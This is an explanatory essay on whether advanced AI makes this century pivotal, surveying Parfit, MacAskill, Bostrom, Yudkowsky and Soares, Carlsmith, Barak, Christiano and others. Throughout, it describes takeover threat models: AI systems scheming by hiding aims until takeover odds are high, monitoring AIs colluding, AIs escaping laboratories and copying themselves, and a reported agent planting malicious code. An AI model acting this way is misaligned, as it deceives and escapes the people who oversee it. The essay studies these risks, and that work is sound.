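# Does AI make this century pivotal through one decisive window or through a gradual transition?

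## What it means to call this century pivotal

The hinge of history claim is that people alive now are at, or very near, the most influential time there will ever be. The name comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. *Hinge of history*, an entry in an online reference work of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), lists the philosopher Toby Ord and the writer Holden Karnofsky among the claim's other supporters. The claim now usually rests on the view that advanced AI will settle what becomes of humanity in the long run, and that this will happen this century. People who accept this view disagree about how it will happen. Some expect one short period with little chance to correct errors, while others expect a long series of AI deployments whose faults people notice and repair as they go.

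Parfit's best-known statements of the claim do not mention AI. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and he argued that this makes the part of moral theory about future generations the most important. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), which uses the phrase "hinge of history", he argued that two centuries of discovery have changed the world faster than ever before, and that people will soon have still greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He wrote that if they act wisely for a few centuries, humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period". He went further in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, saying that if there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, this may be the most critical part of the universe's history, because only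 humans could start a civilisation that fills the galaxy, and humans could also bring the whole thing to an end.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points out that Parfit asserts all this in his writings without arguing for it. Parfit does argue in the 2015 talk that a large asteroid could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, and that the danger falls once people have spread out. In the third volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit (2017) similarly writes that if humanity gets through the next few centuries, its descendants could end these risks by spreading through the galaxy. His claim depends on the danger being temporary more than it may seem to.

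### A danger that passes, an outcome that stays

MacAskill finds two worldviews that could lead someone to Parfit's conclusion. One is the time of perils, a limited period of unusually high existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some equally final loss), followed by lasting safety if humanity survives it. The term comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that on many planets a species discovers science, quickly acquires the means to destroy itself, and then either sets limits on what it may do or perishes. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) estimated that this period lasts a few centuries in the history of a planet 4.5 billion years old, so a visitor who arrived at a random time would have less than one chance in 10 million of hitting it. He concluded that "our leverage on the future is high just now."

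High risk alone does not give a century that leverage. If the risk will be higher in some later century, that century may matter more. If the risk stays high forever, humanity has no long future to protect. A civilisation with a one-in-ten chance of extinction in every century lasts about ten centuries on average, and if it survives this one, it faces the same risk in the next. And if nobody can lower the risk, knowing about it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Defenders of the view therefore need a reason to expect the danger to pass. They have offered two, that wisdom will catch up with technology and that people will settle other planets. Settling other planets would protect fairly well against asteroids but poorly against AI because, as MacAskill observes, a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would not find two planets much harder to conquer than one.

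Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, applies Sagan's picture to the danger from AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He starts from a scene in the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer would like to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence". Amodei calls this period a rite of passage and thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. When the essay was published in January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning of civilisation-level damage. Amodei's time scale is much shorter than Parfit's. He writes that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one or two years away, though he allows that it could take considerably longer.

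The other worldview centers on value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future for so long that later people cannot change it. The concern is whether those values become permanent, rather than whether humanity survives. A tyranny that falls after eighty years, however terrible, does not determine the long-term future. Many past rulers tried to fix the future and failed because they died and could not determine their successors' values. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the AI strategy research group Forethought, MacAskill describes how AI might remove that limit. A dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and the army, and keep copies of the original to check later versions against. Such an AI could keep enforcing the same constitution indefinitely.

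A society can be locked in even when the people in power could change course, if they never will. This is the central case of lock-in, and a definition based on being unable to leave the present state would miss it. The Forethought essay instead uses a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which is based on uncertainty. Before a global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. After it, all of them hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt others. The definition doesn't specify how much smaller the set must be, so lock-in comes in degrees. MacAskill's own estimate also describes a partial reduction in uncertainty. He expects the variance in how valuable the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

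### Influence and pivotality

People who call a time "important" may mean either of two things. MacAskill's hinge claim is about one of them, influence, which he defines as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time rather than investing it. The definition comes from the problem of whether a donor should give now or invest. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, money grows 17,000-fold in two centuries. A donor who cares about the next billion years loses almost nothing by waiting that long, and so ought to wait unless present opportunities, whose quality influence measures, are exceptionally good.

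Influence depends on what people could do with their opportunities, whether or not they take them. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, had great influence even if they kept silent. Influence also depends on what people know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the entire future of the human race but could not have known it. That person lived at a pivotal time without being influential, because they could not have deliberately used resources to do good. A period is pivotal if its events settle the long-run future, whether or not anyone alive knows how to steer it.

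*The hinge of history hypothesis*, by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), identifies a gap in the definition behind this example. Expected good depends on whose probabilities are used, and MacAskill says they should be those of people today. But by those probabilities, the hunter-gatherer could have done an enormous amount of expected good despite their ignorance, and so should count as influential. Mogensen suggests asking what the person would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good given their own beliefs, and then using present-day beliefs to judge the result. With that change, the hunter-gatherer no longer counts as influential, as MacAskill intended. The line between direct spending and investment remains unclear. Winning more people over to impartial altruism counts as investment, while shaping the values of an age seems to count as direct spending, and it is hard to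 see why the two should be classified differently.

Mogensen also objects that MacAskill's claim is different from Parfit's. MacAskill's version is that people today are among the most influential of a truly astronomical number who will ever live, which assumes that humanity survives. Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. Anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true could stop worrying about extinction this century, which is the opposite of what Parfit meant.

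Pivotality is the first property to consider when asking how AI will affect the long run, because AI could settle the future whether or not anyone understands what is going on. What people should do about it, however, depends on that understanding. The distinction also explains MacAskill's own position. He thinks the hinge claim is quite unlikely because of prior probabilities and the growth of knowledge. Yet he later told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he now works on preparing for human-level AI, which he takes seriously as a possibility within a few years. These views are consistent because a century can settle a good part of what is still open without being the best time in all of history to spend a unit of resources.

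### Four questions that people run together

When people argue about whether AI makes this century pivotal, they often treat four questions as one: how fast AI advances, whether it advances smoothly or in jumps, whether people can reverse mistakes, and in which century this happens. Much of the confusion comes from the word "takeoff", which refers loosely to the course of events around the arrival of powerful AI. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* catalogues the word's meanings because people who argue for a "slow" or a "fast" takeoff often mean quite different things.

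Speed depends on how much calendar time a change takes, while smoothness depends on the size of the steps from one system to the next. An ability that grows by 2 per cent a day improves smoothly, yet it multiplies more than a thousandfold within a year. A field that leaps overnight once in two decades and otherwise stands still is slow but not smooth. *Continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that assumptions about continuity in different dimensions are separate in principle but finds them strongly correlated in practice. That may well be true of forecasters' assumptions, but it is weak evidence that the different kinds of continuity will occur together in reality.

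People can reverse a mistake only if somebody notices it and has the means and the power to repair it before the damage becomes permanent. Speed matters because repairs take time. A six-month correction lag (the time between an AI failure and an effective repair) is a nuisance in a transition that takes forty years, but could be fatal in one that takes four months. However, a slow transition can still cause losses that nobody can repair, and some errors that spread very quickly are easy to undo.

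When the transition happens is a further question. If a decisive window came in the 2130s, believers in such windows would be right about AI, but the claim about this century would be false. Parfit's "next few centuries" would cover a window in either century. The Forethought essay cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which in August 2025 gave a 90 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across the board) by 2100, on one definition. That supports the claim that AGI will arrive early, but does not by itself support the claim that the long-run future will be settled early. A gradual transition could also come early. *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* argues that, for any given difficulty of building AGI, a gradual takeoff implies an earlier date.

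Leaving aside the date and the smoothness, we can sort the main positions on AI and this century into four cells by duration and reversibility, as follows.

| | People can still correct serious errors | Serious errors become permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Short: months or a few years** | Many decisions in a few years (those that leave room for repair) | Decisive window; many decisions in a few years (those that do not) |
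| **Long: decades or more** | Correctable series | Gradual change that nobody can undo |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky are most closely associated with the decisive window. In their scenario, an AI improves its own intelligence, perhaps within days or weeks, until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all human opposition if it tried. The correctable series is the opposite, a gradual process whose choices can be revised. An intermediate position spans the whole top row. On this view, a few years might bring many separate choices about weapons, political power, digital minds and space, some open to revision and others final.

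The bottom right cell is the easiest to overlook because "gradual" suggests that a transition can be corrected, even when it can't. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table of rival forecasts, includes two that differ on this point but agree on most others. AI researchers Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo both expect large changes in the world before AI reaches the critical level, an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI), and no sudden leap by one project past everyone else. But Kokotajlo expects one project to gain a decisive advantage by widening a lead or outspending its rivals, while Christiano expects no project to gain one.

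Power can also become permanent much more slowly. The Forethought essay describes a world government whose leaders can at first be confident of only ten years in office. They use those ten years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". An observer in year five would see an ordinary government with a limited hold on power, and would have no obvious reason to think that the time to correct it was running out.

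## The case for a short decisive window

The argument for a decisive window has four steps. First, AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Second, one system or group pulls far ahead of the rest. Third, its lead gives it a decisive strategic advantage. Fourth, its goals persist because nobody is left who could overturn them. If every step holds, the long-run future depends on the goals of the leading system, or of the people in charge of it, during a period that might last only months.

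### AI that improves AI

The first step goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good was hopeful about this and thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

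Good's reasoning shows that the process could continue without people, but not how fast it would go or how much each design would improve on the last. The outcome depends heavily on the size of successive improvements. Suppose each improvement makes possible another one *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.9, the improvements shrink toward zero and add up to only ten times the first. If *r* is 1.1, the fiftieth improvement is more than a hundred times as large as the first. The speed in calendar time also depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which might be a day or a year.

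The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the change would be abrupt. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a post on the history of the debate, quotes his reasoning. People who improve computers keep roughly the same brains, but an AI that rewrites its own algorithms becomes a better researcher with each gain. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to stall quickly or to keep accelerating. Steady progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

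The post accepts that progress would be very fast once AI reached human level, and reports that people who work on AI safety roughly agree. But a sudden break also requires AI to go abruptly from being unable to improve itself to being able to. Otherwise, AI that helps a little with research will come before AI that does all of it, and progress will speed up well before human level. Most technologies that attract a lot of effort develop this way. Early guns were in some ways worse than crossbows, and they improved through many separate inventions. Nuclear weapons were different because a chain reaction requires several breakthroughs at once. It is hard to tell from the history of other technologies which pattern AI will follow.

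Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the current form of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the supplement, they grant that AI progress looks incremental by some measures but reply that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. As someone adds uranium to a pile, the number of new neutrons each neutron produces rises smoothly from just below one to just above one, and a reaction that would have died out instead keeps growing. They think intelligence may have such thresholds too. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger, and although our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, only humans have reached the moon.

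This comparison is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so a threshold that mattered for hominids may not exist for AI. By their own figures, AI models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, whose size is an unofficial estimate, without a change like the one from chimpanzee to human. A factor of three or four in size therefore can't be enough on its own. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* suggests that the apparent jump came instead from a change in selection, because evolution selected for intelligence only indirectly and intermittently, and then strongly for a short time. AI developers have been aiming at capability all along, so we shouldn't expect the same jump in AI.

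Yudkowsky and Soares don't need a threshold for their main conclusion, however. They need only assume that AI will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. A threshold matters to them mainly because it would leave little time between the first alarming signs and catastrophe. So their argument that humanity gets only one chance doesn't imply that the window is short. If AI took forty years to reach the dangerous level, people would have that long to prepare, but they still might not be able to recover from a mistake once it got there.

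### From a lead to a lasting advantage

The middle steps draw most on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He compares humans facing a superintelligent AI to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Our fate would similarly depend on the AI, except that we get to make the first move. In a review of the book, Miles Brundage notes that Bostrom thinks people should take a fast or moderate takeoff quite seriously, though he doesn't rule out a slow one.

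In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) summarises Bostrom's argument that a group or an AI with a decisive strategic advantage could form what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. Whether any project gains such an advantage depends on how far it is ahead of its rivals. In the historical cases Bostrom looks at, the leaders were a few months to a few years ahead.

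A lead of that length matters much more when progress is fast. Suppose two projects follow the same path thirteen weeks apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19 per cent ahead. If it doubles every week, the leader is more than 8,000 times as capable. The second project may be progressing rapidly and still be far behind when the first reaches superintelligence. The gap narrows if ideas leak, if rivals can copy the leader's code, or if a government regulates the leader or seizes its gains. Bostrom expects that states which saw an intelligence explosion coming might try to monitor the projects or take control of them, though a small project that was secret from the start would be hard to trace.

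Christiano disputes this step in a reply included in Grace's summary. New technologies usually spread, and a small group with a technical lead still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thinks is conceivable but unlikely. A team with a hundred times the budget would need only a hundredfold increase, but a project that large would be harder to hide.

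Commenters on Grace's summary objected that an actor could dominate the world without producing half its output, citing Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others pointed out that the Spaniards had many local allies and carried diseases to which the population had no immunity. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge. Christiano's estimate concerns economic competition and is less useful as a guide to such conflicts. Still, he expects governments to confiscate a dominant firm's assets before the firm can take theirs.

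Whoever gains a decisive advantage may also choose not to use it. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post about a scenario of rapid AI progress, compares superintelligence to the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb, but the United States let the advantage lapse and accepted the Cold War. The post concludes that whoever gets superintelligence first will have a strong incentive to use it, but the United States had a similar incentive and didn't act on it.

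Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. One reason, a reader of Grace's summary suggests, is that the United States would probably have refused a 50/50 gamble between global supremacy and destruction, whereas an AI with goals for the whole reachable universe might accept it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists the premises that lead from such an advantage to catastrophe. One is that the superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth under its control. Another, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's capability doesn't determine what it ultimately wants. A third, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching them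 off.

The last step is that the winner's goals persist, as they would with MacAskill's AI that enforces a constitution indefinitely. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of Bostrom's next chapter, a singleton that was patient, careful about existential risks and free of opponents could take over much of the accessible universe, even if it were no more intelligent than humanity is now. Bostrom estimates that the matter and energy there could support at least 10<sup>85</sup> computational operations, enough to emulate 10<sup>58</sup> human lives. On this account, a few months of AI development would determine how nearly everything humanity might ever reach is used.

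In this original form, the argument fails if any one step fails. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 41 per cent chance of holding. Anyone who starts with a very low prior for such a window will want stronger support than that for each step. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs fewer steps because it doesn't require one project to outrun the others, but it depends much more on what people can learn by testing.

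### Why tests on weaker systems may not carry over

Aligning an AI means giving it goals and motives that fit what people intend. Yudkowsky and Soares divide that effort into the periods before and after AI is powerful enough to kill everyone if it prefers to. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they argue that developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. Steven Adler points out in his review of their book that a failed attempt would kill everyone, including the fellow scientists who might otherwise have carried on the work.

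They illustrate the problem with a co-worker named Bob. Suppose people want to know whether Bob would make a good dictator of their country, so they first make him mock dictator of their town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up and deny him the job. The trial therefore tells them little about what he would do with real power, such as the ability to order the army to intimidate parliament. Similarly, a weak AI may cooperate with its developers only because it sees no realistic alternative.

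One way around this is to convince an AI that it has a chance to take over when it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI dumb enough to be fooled. Being told about a weapon is also different from building one and understanding it in detail. Researchers might instead read an AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with real power. That prediction would rest on a theory of how its mind changes as it becomes more capable or builds successors smarter than itself, and nobody could have tested that theory on an AI that could actually take over.

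Bob might be hiding his intentions, but tests can also mislead when nobody is hiding anything. Newton's mechanics predicts a vast range of phenomena extremely well but fails at speeds close to that of light. The early clues to this failure were slight, such as a small oddity in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for an interstellar delivery and will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists with extensive evidence for Newton's mechanics would wrongly feel ready to accept.

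Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to proposals for several superintelligences that police one another. The arrangement would have to work the first time everyone's life depended on it. So they don't think a contest among many AI companies removes the problem, even if no company ever gains the lead Bostrom describes.

This argument has considerable merit, but its force depends on how different the two periods are. Newton's laws fail badly near the speed of light but are accurate enough to send probes to other planets. Methods that work on weaker AI might also work well enough on stronger AI. Yudkowsky and Soares give strong reasons not to take this for granted, but they don't show that the methods will fail, and the example of the aliens assumes a failure that we know about only with hindsight.

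### What makes a try critical

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, examines the claim that people must succeed on the "first critical try". He ties that try to the first point, if there is one, at which AI has a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. Before that point, people are safe because AI couldn't take over even if it tried. From then on, their safety depends on AI choosing not to.

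Several features of this situation are less alarming than the phrase "critical try" suggests. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison and the drinker would never learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because poison is extremely unlikely. Nobody would survive any existential catastrophe to learn from it, so calling something a critical try describes how bad a failure would be but not how likely it is. Similarly, someone who never wants an upset stomach from bottled water needs the first bottle and every later one to be fine.

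Success in an uncertain try also doesn't always require skill. Carlsmith imagines a developer deciding whether to deploy an AI that seems aligned but might be scheming, that is, faking good behaviour to gain power later. AI trained in the usual way might not scheme, in which case the deployment would be safe even though the developer had never worked out how to prevent scheming. Carlsmith still thinks that going ahead under such uncertainty would be extremely frightening.

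People also learn from failures that don't kill everyone. They might catch an AI trying to take over and study what it did. They also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that resemble the dangerous ones closely enough. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that such practice won't be possible with AI, perhaps because the AI will be working to defeat the tests. That claim needs its own argument, separate from the argument that failure would be final.

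In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development with the space programme. In 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed its crew during a launch simulation. NASA's engineers understood every component, traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and changed the design. Six of the seven craft that NASA later sent to land on the moon did so. The first attempt succeeded because the engineers already understood the machine almost completely. When an AI misbehaves, by contrast, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside.

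Measurements are not enough to warn people of danger if they lack the theory to interpret them. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the *Titan*, a submersible that carried tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its makers fitted the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges to warn them if it weakened. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody in the company recognised this as an emergency. The *Titan* made several more dives and imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

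These cases support Carlsmith's point as much as they count against it. He claims only that people could learn enough from small failures. Both cases suggest that whether they do depends on how well they understand the machine. That understanding can improve with time and effort, so the outcome also depends on how long people have before a critical try.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage. His categories show that the "first critical try" needn't be a single event. He doesn't sort them by how long they take, so the last column of the table gives the timing his descriptions suggest.

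| Kind of advantage | What would disempower humanity | What people could do to avoid it | How it would unfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | One AI agent tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to any single agent | A fairly sharp moment |
| **Coordination** | A set of agents tries together | Depend less on AI agents to restrain other AI agents, and block their means of coordinating | A slow build-up and a sudden end |
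| **Short-term correlation** | Many agents seek power at about the same time without coordinating | Make sure society could survive many failures at once, which is hard | A slow build-up, then a rapid collapse |
| **Long-term correlation** | Many agents seek power over a long period without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before the next | A drawn-out loss of control |

In the unilateral case, which is the one most people have in mind, an AI might copy and improve itself so quickly that it could defeat all human opposition alone. Carlsmith treats all copies of a model as roughly one agent if they work towards the same goals, so a million copies of one system could still have a unilateral advantage. He thinks people should work to ensure that no single AI is ever in this position. They could do so by keeping power widely distributed and continuing to improve defensive technology.

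But the defences may create a coordination advantage. People might need a superintelligent AI in charge of cybersecurity to stop a superintelligent hacker, and an AI-run army to hold off another one. These systems could take over by acting together, even if none could do so alone. Carlsmith thinks this will be hard to avoid if development continues without slowing. Simpler tools whose behaviour humans can verify would help, as would non-agentic AI, which doesn't pursue goals of its own. People could also try to keep AI agents from communicating privately, although he doubts this would work against highly superintelligent ones.

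Many separate AI systems could try to seize power at the same time even if they couldn't communicate. If a war weakened the institutions that keep them in check, each might conclude that it would gain by acting immediately. One visible rebellion could have the same effect if other systems joined it in the hope of sharing the gains. Society might become vulnerable over years, as it came to rely on AI, and then collapse in days or weeks. It would be hard to say whether the decisive moment was the shock or the earlier decisions that left society unable to survive it.

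To illustrate long-term correlation, Carlsmith imagines an AI that escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country. Another AI later does the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have recovered full control before the second begins, but if they are only a few days apart, people have to deal with both at once. The outcome depends on whether people can correct one failure before the next begins. Of the four kinds of correlation, this one fits a short decisive window least well, because humanity could lose control through a series of events that each looked manageable.

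Even a unilateral advantage may not arrive at a definite time. Carlsmith notes that any takeover attempt has some probability of success, so there might be a succession of AI systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. People also might not know that a critical try was under way. They would then be living at a pivotal time in the sense used earlier, but with no particular influence over it beyond their preparations.

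Success on the first try would not necessarily end the danger, either. Carlsmith points out that people might go on to build an even more powerful AI that could also take over. The decisive window closes only if something about the first success makes later attempts safe. Otherwise, each new generation of AI brings the same risk. An aligned AI that protected humanity against later ones might make them safe, as might a singleton of the kind Bostrom describes.

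### First try or last try

Critics of the window view object to calling this a "first" try. They argue that the first general AI systems are weak, and that people will have built and aligned many of them before any could overpower humanity. If one eventually does, it will be the last of a long series of tries, and the earlier ones will have taught people how hard alignment is.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, develops the objection in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat a continuous process as if it had only two stages. In his version of their story, many generations of Bob do real work with growing responsibilities, perhaps as mayor of a town, then governor of a province, then leader of a country. Barak argues that the window view requires all of these Bobs to hide their intentions perfectly while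 still failing at other tasks. He expects a run of visible failures, each worse than the last, before any that kills everyone. He doesn't claim that people will respond well to them, and writes that humanity might have many shots and miss them all.

Yudkowsky replied that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." At some point, failure starts to kill the people who would have learned from it, however small the last step was. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* illustrates this with the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769. He could draw on decades of work on steam pumps, but pumps don't need brakes, and he neglected to include them in his vehicle. He allegedly drove it into a wall. Similarly, a company might detect and fix every fault in one AI, then build a stronger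 one with a fault that the old tests miss. The new fault might be easy to fix, but the AI would get out of control before anyone could do so.

A reader pointed out in a comment on that post that the example shows a new and catastrophic fault could appear at any step in a gradual process, but not that one is likely at the next step when the last several have gone well. Cugnot's move from pumps to vehicles was also a large change in what the machine was for. Whether the move from one AI to the next is as large depends on how different they are and on how much more power people give the new one.

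An AI that waits is a harder problem. One participant in the discussion of Barak's post describes an AI whose chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts only when it believes the chance has reached 23 per cent. Its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days. They might trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, but it would then act on day 18, leaving them with an 18 per cent risk of losing control for good. If the AI waits until it believes the chance is 99 per cent, the same trick provokes an attempt with a 94 per cent chance of success. In practice, the developers wouldn't know how the AI decides when to act or what it believes about its chances.

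Barak objects that this treats AI as a single entity that cares only about taking over. Several companies will run many copies of many models, and some would act too early and get caught. A model would also have to hold back for the sake of a later model it regarded as its ally. He expects AI with hidden goals to pursue smaller goals along the way, in the laboratory or in the world, where people would notice.

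Another participant describes how researchers could still miss the problem. Suppose AI systems can reliably hide their aims at one level of ability but can take over only at a much higher one. Researchers could then study scheming only in the weaker systems they can catch, but their methods would have to work all the way up to the higher level. The systems they catch might also differ from those that escape detection, because they are bad at hiding. Barak agrees that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but he thinks work on current models can still yield useful insights, even if the insight is that the problem is getting worse.

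The disagreement is therefore largely about the order in which AI acquires its abilities. If AI can do noticeable harm well before it can hide its aims, people will be able to learn from repeated attempts to control it. If it can hide its aims first, early attempts may look successful when they aren't, and people may draw the wrong lesson from them. Either order is possible even if AI progresses smoothly.

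Recent experience somewhat supports Barak's prediction that visible failures would come before any AI could take over. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (August 2026) described several actions by advanced AI systems that their creators had not intended, including an attempt by an Anthropic agent to plant malicious code in open-source software. But failures that people catch are weak evidence of what a system able to avoid detection would do. One participant in the discussion would be more reassured by repeated failures much closer to the fatal one, such as an AI that took over its developer's data centre before people shut it down. He expected progress to be continuous but too fast for such failures to come first.

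Expert opinion seems to have moved away from the idea of a single chance, partly because companies release successive models and can adjust their methods each time, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues that safeguards can develop incrementally along with the models. But this is evidence about development so far, and the window view has always been compatible with many successful attempts before the critical one.

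Some people who fear a short window want to make it longer. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, proposed slowing research to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. More time would let people study each generation of AI before building the next, and might let them understand AI the way NASA understood its rockets. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, however, the first system able to take over would still be one that nobody had been able to test in conditions where it could do so.

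## The case for a long series of correctable deployments

Barak's prediction that many visible failures will come before any fatal one fits a broader view of AI development as a series of deployments that people can correct as they go. On this view, by the time an AI could do permanent damage, people would have years of experience with its predecessors and plenty of other AI systems to help them.

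### Weaker systems come first

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) proposed the best-known test of this view. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, as quoted by AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time of world output at about 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 per cent a year, so in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow more than six times as fast as it does now for years before the most extreme changes began.

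Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make. He therefore expected somebody to build slightly weaker AI before the most powerful kind, and expected the weaker AI to be very valuable already. He thought AI that could raise growth to perhaps 50 per cent would come before AI that could double world output in a year, and he guessed that the gap between them would be years, rather than months or decades. He expected military power to develop in the same way. A project that built the strongest AI would then face rivals and governments whose own AI was nearly as good, which would make it much harder to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

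"Slow" is misleading here, because weaker AI would start to transform the world before the strongest AI existed. Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner, a phrasing Yudkowsky later called disingenuous. The test also doesn't guarantee much time. A four-year doubling followed at once by a one-year doubling would pass it, and the whole change would take five years. Bostrom reserves "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries and calls one that lasts months or years "moderate". Christiano expected people to have a few years, and warned that they could easily fail in that time unless they had prepared. His argument gives reason to expect warnings, but not a long period in which to act on them.

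### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They separate three processes that people often lump together as "AI progress". Researchers invent new methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products. Then people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work, which is called diffusion. Invention can be very fast without making the other two fast.

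Products lag behind the methods they use wherever mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving, which produced better data. But their progress took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely expand each round of driving very far beyond the last. AI may also have to learn on the job, one organisation at a time, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten.

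Diffusion is slower still in areas where safety matters. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis.

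Even where safety matters less, people need time to reorganise their work. Electric power brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The systems they used were much weaker than today's. Electricity is better evidence that reorganisation takes time, although AI might help people redesign a factory, which electricity couldn't do.

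This argument is in tension with Christiano's expectation that weaker AI will transform the economy before the strongest AI arrives. If companies take decades to adopt AI while laboratories keep improving it, the strongest AI could arrive in a world much like the present one, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that AI does its good and harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. An AI that improved its own design would still lack money, legal authority and access to machinery until somebody granted them. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought in 2025 that AI was nowhere near improving itself this way, but their main argument doesn't depend on that.

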